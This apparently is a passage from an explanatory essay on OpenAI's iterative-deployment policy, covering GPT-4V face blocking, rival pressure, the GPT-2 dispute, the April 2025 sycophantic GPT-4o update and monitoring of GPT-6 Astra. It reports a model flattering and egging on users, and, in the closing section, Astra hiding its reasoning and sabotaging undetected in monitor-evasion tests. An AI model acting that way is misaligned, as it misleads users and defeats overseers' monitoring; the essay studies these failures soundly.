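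A bigger audience helps mainly with finding rare faults. Suppose a trial has 1,000 users, a public release has a million, and each user has ten conversations. A fault that appears once in every 1,000 conversations will turn up about ten times in the trial, which is probably enough for someone to notice it. It will turn up about 10,000 times after the release, but the developer will learn nothing new from most of those cases. A fault that appears once in a million conversations has only about a 1% chance of turning up in the trial, but will turn up about ten times after the release.

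A wide release is useful for discovering rare faults, but an inefficient way to discover common ones. Most of the faults Agarwal discussed, such as bias and easy-to-write jailbreaks, were common ones that the team already knew about. OpenAI could have learned a lot more about them from a larger trial.

Agarwal recognised that the harm might not stay small. She told Heaven that the stakes were "a lot higher" than six months earlier, though still lower than they might be in another year. She also said that what counts as acceptable depends on the use. Google and Microsoft had got into trouble over single factual errors because people expect a search engine to be right, whereas a "playful chatbot" can behave quite differently. If so, lessons from one product may not carry over to another, since invented details that might amuse someone who wants a story could mislead someone looking up a medicine.

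### Image analysis and the faces OpenAI blocked

OpenAI was more cautious with image analysis. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model could respond to pictures as well as text, but most users could only send it text. The exceptions included some users of Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers.

Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, took part in the trial. The New York Times reported his experience in July 2023, in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted. Mosen used the feature in a hotel bathroom to find out which dispensers held shampoo, conditioner and shower gel. It was not always right, and once described buttons that a remote control did not have. Then the app stopped describing people's faces to him and showed a message that the faces had been obscured for privacy reasons. Mosen was disappointed because he felt he should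 have the same information as a sighted person.

Agarwal said the model could mainly identify public figures. It recognised Sam Altman, for example, but no one else who worked at OpenAI. It could also get names wrong, especially for someone "on the threshold of being famous". OpenAI was worried that the model would judge people's gender or emotional state from their faces. Laws in Illinois and Europe also require companies to get consent before using biometric data such as a faceprint. Agarwal had studied similar problems in CLIP two years earlier.

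Agarwal pointed out that software for recognising celebrities already existed. Her argument for releasing ChatGPT had also relied on a comparison with an existing product, but this time OpenAI didn't consider the comparison sufficient. She said the company wanted a "two-way conversation with the public" and was "very on board with" the answer being "We actually don't want any of it". Her approach to learning from use therefore allows for withholding a feature altogether.

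The trial grew from nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers to 16,000 by September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). That month the app went from blurring faces to rejecting any photograph that contained one, David Redmond wrote in an article for Vision Ireland, a sight-loss charity. Many users were furious. Be My Eyes said in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), published on 18 September, that it wanted to describe faces, not identify them, and that without descriptions blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The next morning the app was describing faces again. Redmond asked the chief executive why but got no explanation. He thought the privacy concerns had some basis, since the app had once told him someone's name without his asking.

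On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it was making image analysis broadly available. Agarwal had led the policy research, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023). More than a thousand other testers had tried the feature over three months. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse to identify people, guess their age or race, or draw conclusions that a photograph could not support, such as someone's job. In the company's own tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person. OpenAI was designing protections that would let Be My Eyes describe faces without naming anyone. OpenAI left open whether models should identify public figures and whether blind people should get special consideration.

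So OpenAI released most of the feature and held back identification. The trial had lasted about six months and grown gradually, which gave the company time to find problems while relatively few people were affected. But the public conversation was one-sided. Blind testers could complain when the app stopped describing faces, and the descriptions came back, but the people in their photographs had no similar way to object.

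Wider use has since raised another concern, that models trained on conventional standards of beauty could affect how blind people feel about themselves. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* describes how Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, uses the app to assess her appearance.

### Harm to other people and pressure on rivals

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". He also said that no other industry could do this (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

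ChatGPT can harm people who don't use it, such as those who receive spam that someone else wrote with it. The usual reply to critics, that people choose to use a chatbot and that OpenAI warned them about ChatGPT's faults, doesn't address this harm. Agarwal and her co-authors had acknowledged in 2022 that what is good for a user may be bad for society, giving fully automated copywriting as an example.

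Chaudhry's comparison with other industries is too strong, though. Drug companies also discover rare side effects after a medicine goes on sale, but they first have to test it on volunteers and persuade a regulator that it is safe enough. OpenAI decided on its own to release ChatGPT.

Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report argued that ChatGPT's launch had overshadowed the message of caution in GPT-4's system card. It said that competitors had rushed to catch up by speeding up or getting around their own safety reviews, and that Google had created a "green lane" for faster releases.

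News reports from the time support this. Four weeks before the launch, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google, said it would not be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce material without controls, according to Fortune (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reports that by late January, employees at Google and Meta were describing pressure to move faster, potentially at the expense of safety. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said the chatbot his company had released three months before ChatGPT was boring "because it was made safe". Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, in March. In the AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, managing director Sarah Myers West calls the competition "a race to the bottom".

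OpenAI can fairly reply that its rivals made their own decisions and that its staff didn't expect ChatGPT to be such a success. That is a reasonable excuse for the first launch but a poor one for later launches, when the company knew how competitors might react. Learning from use also has a gap, because OpenAI can learn a lot from its users' conversations but can't find out from them that another company has shortened a safety review.

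### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI restated its position in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive suddenly, but now expected a series of gradually more useful systems. Under the older view, OpenAI wrote, developers should treat current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2 in 2019. It now held that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

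Miles Brundage, the first author listed on the 2022 post and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to this history. OpenAI had first withheld GPT-2, then released part of it, and released the full model months later. Brundage said this was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had shared lessons at each step. He denied that the caution had anything to do with expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to justify a delay.

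Brundage has the better argument. Releasing a model in stages is a way of learning from use, and it was not wrong to check whether GPT-2 was dangerous just because it turned out not to be very dangerous. The burden of proof also matters for judging ChatGPT, since Agarwal's team had looked for new kinds of risk, not for proof that a public launch was safe.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's new systems could be very different from earlier ones. OpenAI partly accepted this, writing that insights from earlier models were "useful but not definitive". It said that if a future model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit the model to trusted users or constrained settings, or release only tools that the model had developed.

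### The flattering update of April 2025

A few weeks later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a minor update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

One of the changes was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

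The new version did well in most of OpenAI's tests. The company also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and decided to go ahead. It later called that decision "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

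Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that within days, real use exposed a fault that the tests had missed, and that OpenAI fixed it quickly. Critics can answer that the testers' doubts were a good enough reason to wait. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the old model could not undo any decisions people had already made on the new model's advice.

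The critics have the stronger case, because the small trial failed in a way that a larger one might have repeated. User feedback is a poor way to detect a fault that users enjoy, and in this case it probably helped cause the fault. Trager's condition was not enough either, since OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle". The company said it would block future launches over problems like this even if the numbers looked good, and would sometimes let volunteers try a new version first.

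### Release policy in 2026

OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures its tests had missed, and that the company paused access while it improved the safeguards.

OpenAI also put more restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At that level, a developer can't assume that early harms will be small or reversible.

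OpenAI therefore delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. It planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, then expand access for people defending computer systems. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop work that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

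These limits applied mainly to the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI planned to offer the general version to a limited set of organisations first, then to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI therefore had far less time to learn from a small group than the six months it had spent on image analysis, so it relied more on its tests and monitors.

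The monitors also have weaknesses. They rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. Astra sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage without being caught. Learning from use becomes much harder if a model can hide what it is doing. OpenAI's evidence that Astra could do so came largely from tests in which it was told to evade the monitors, and in other tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions.
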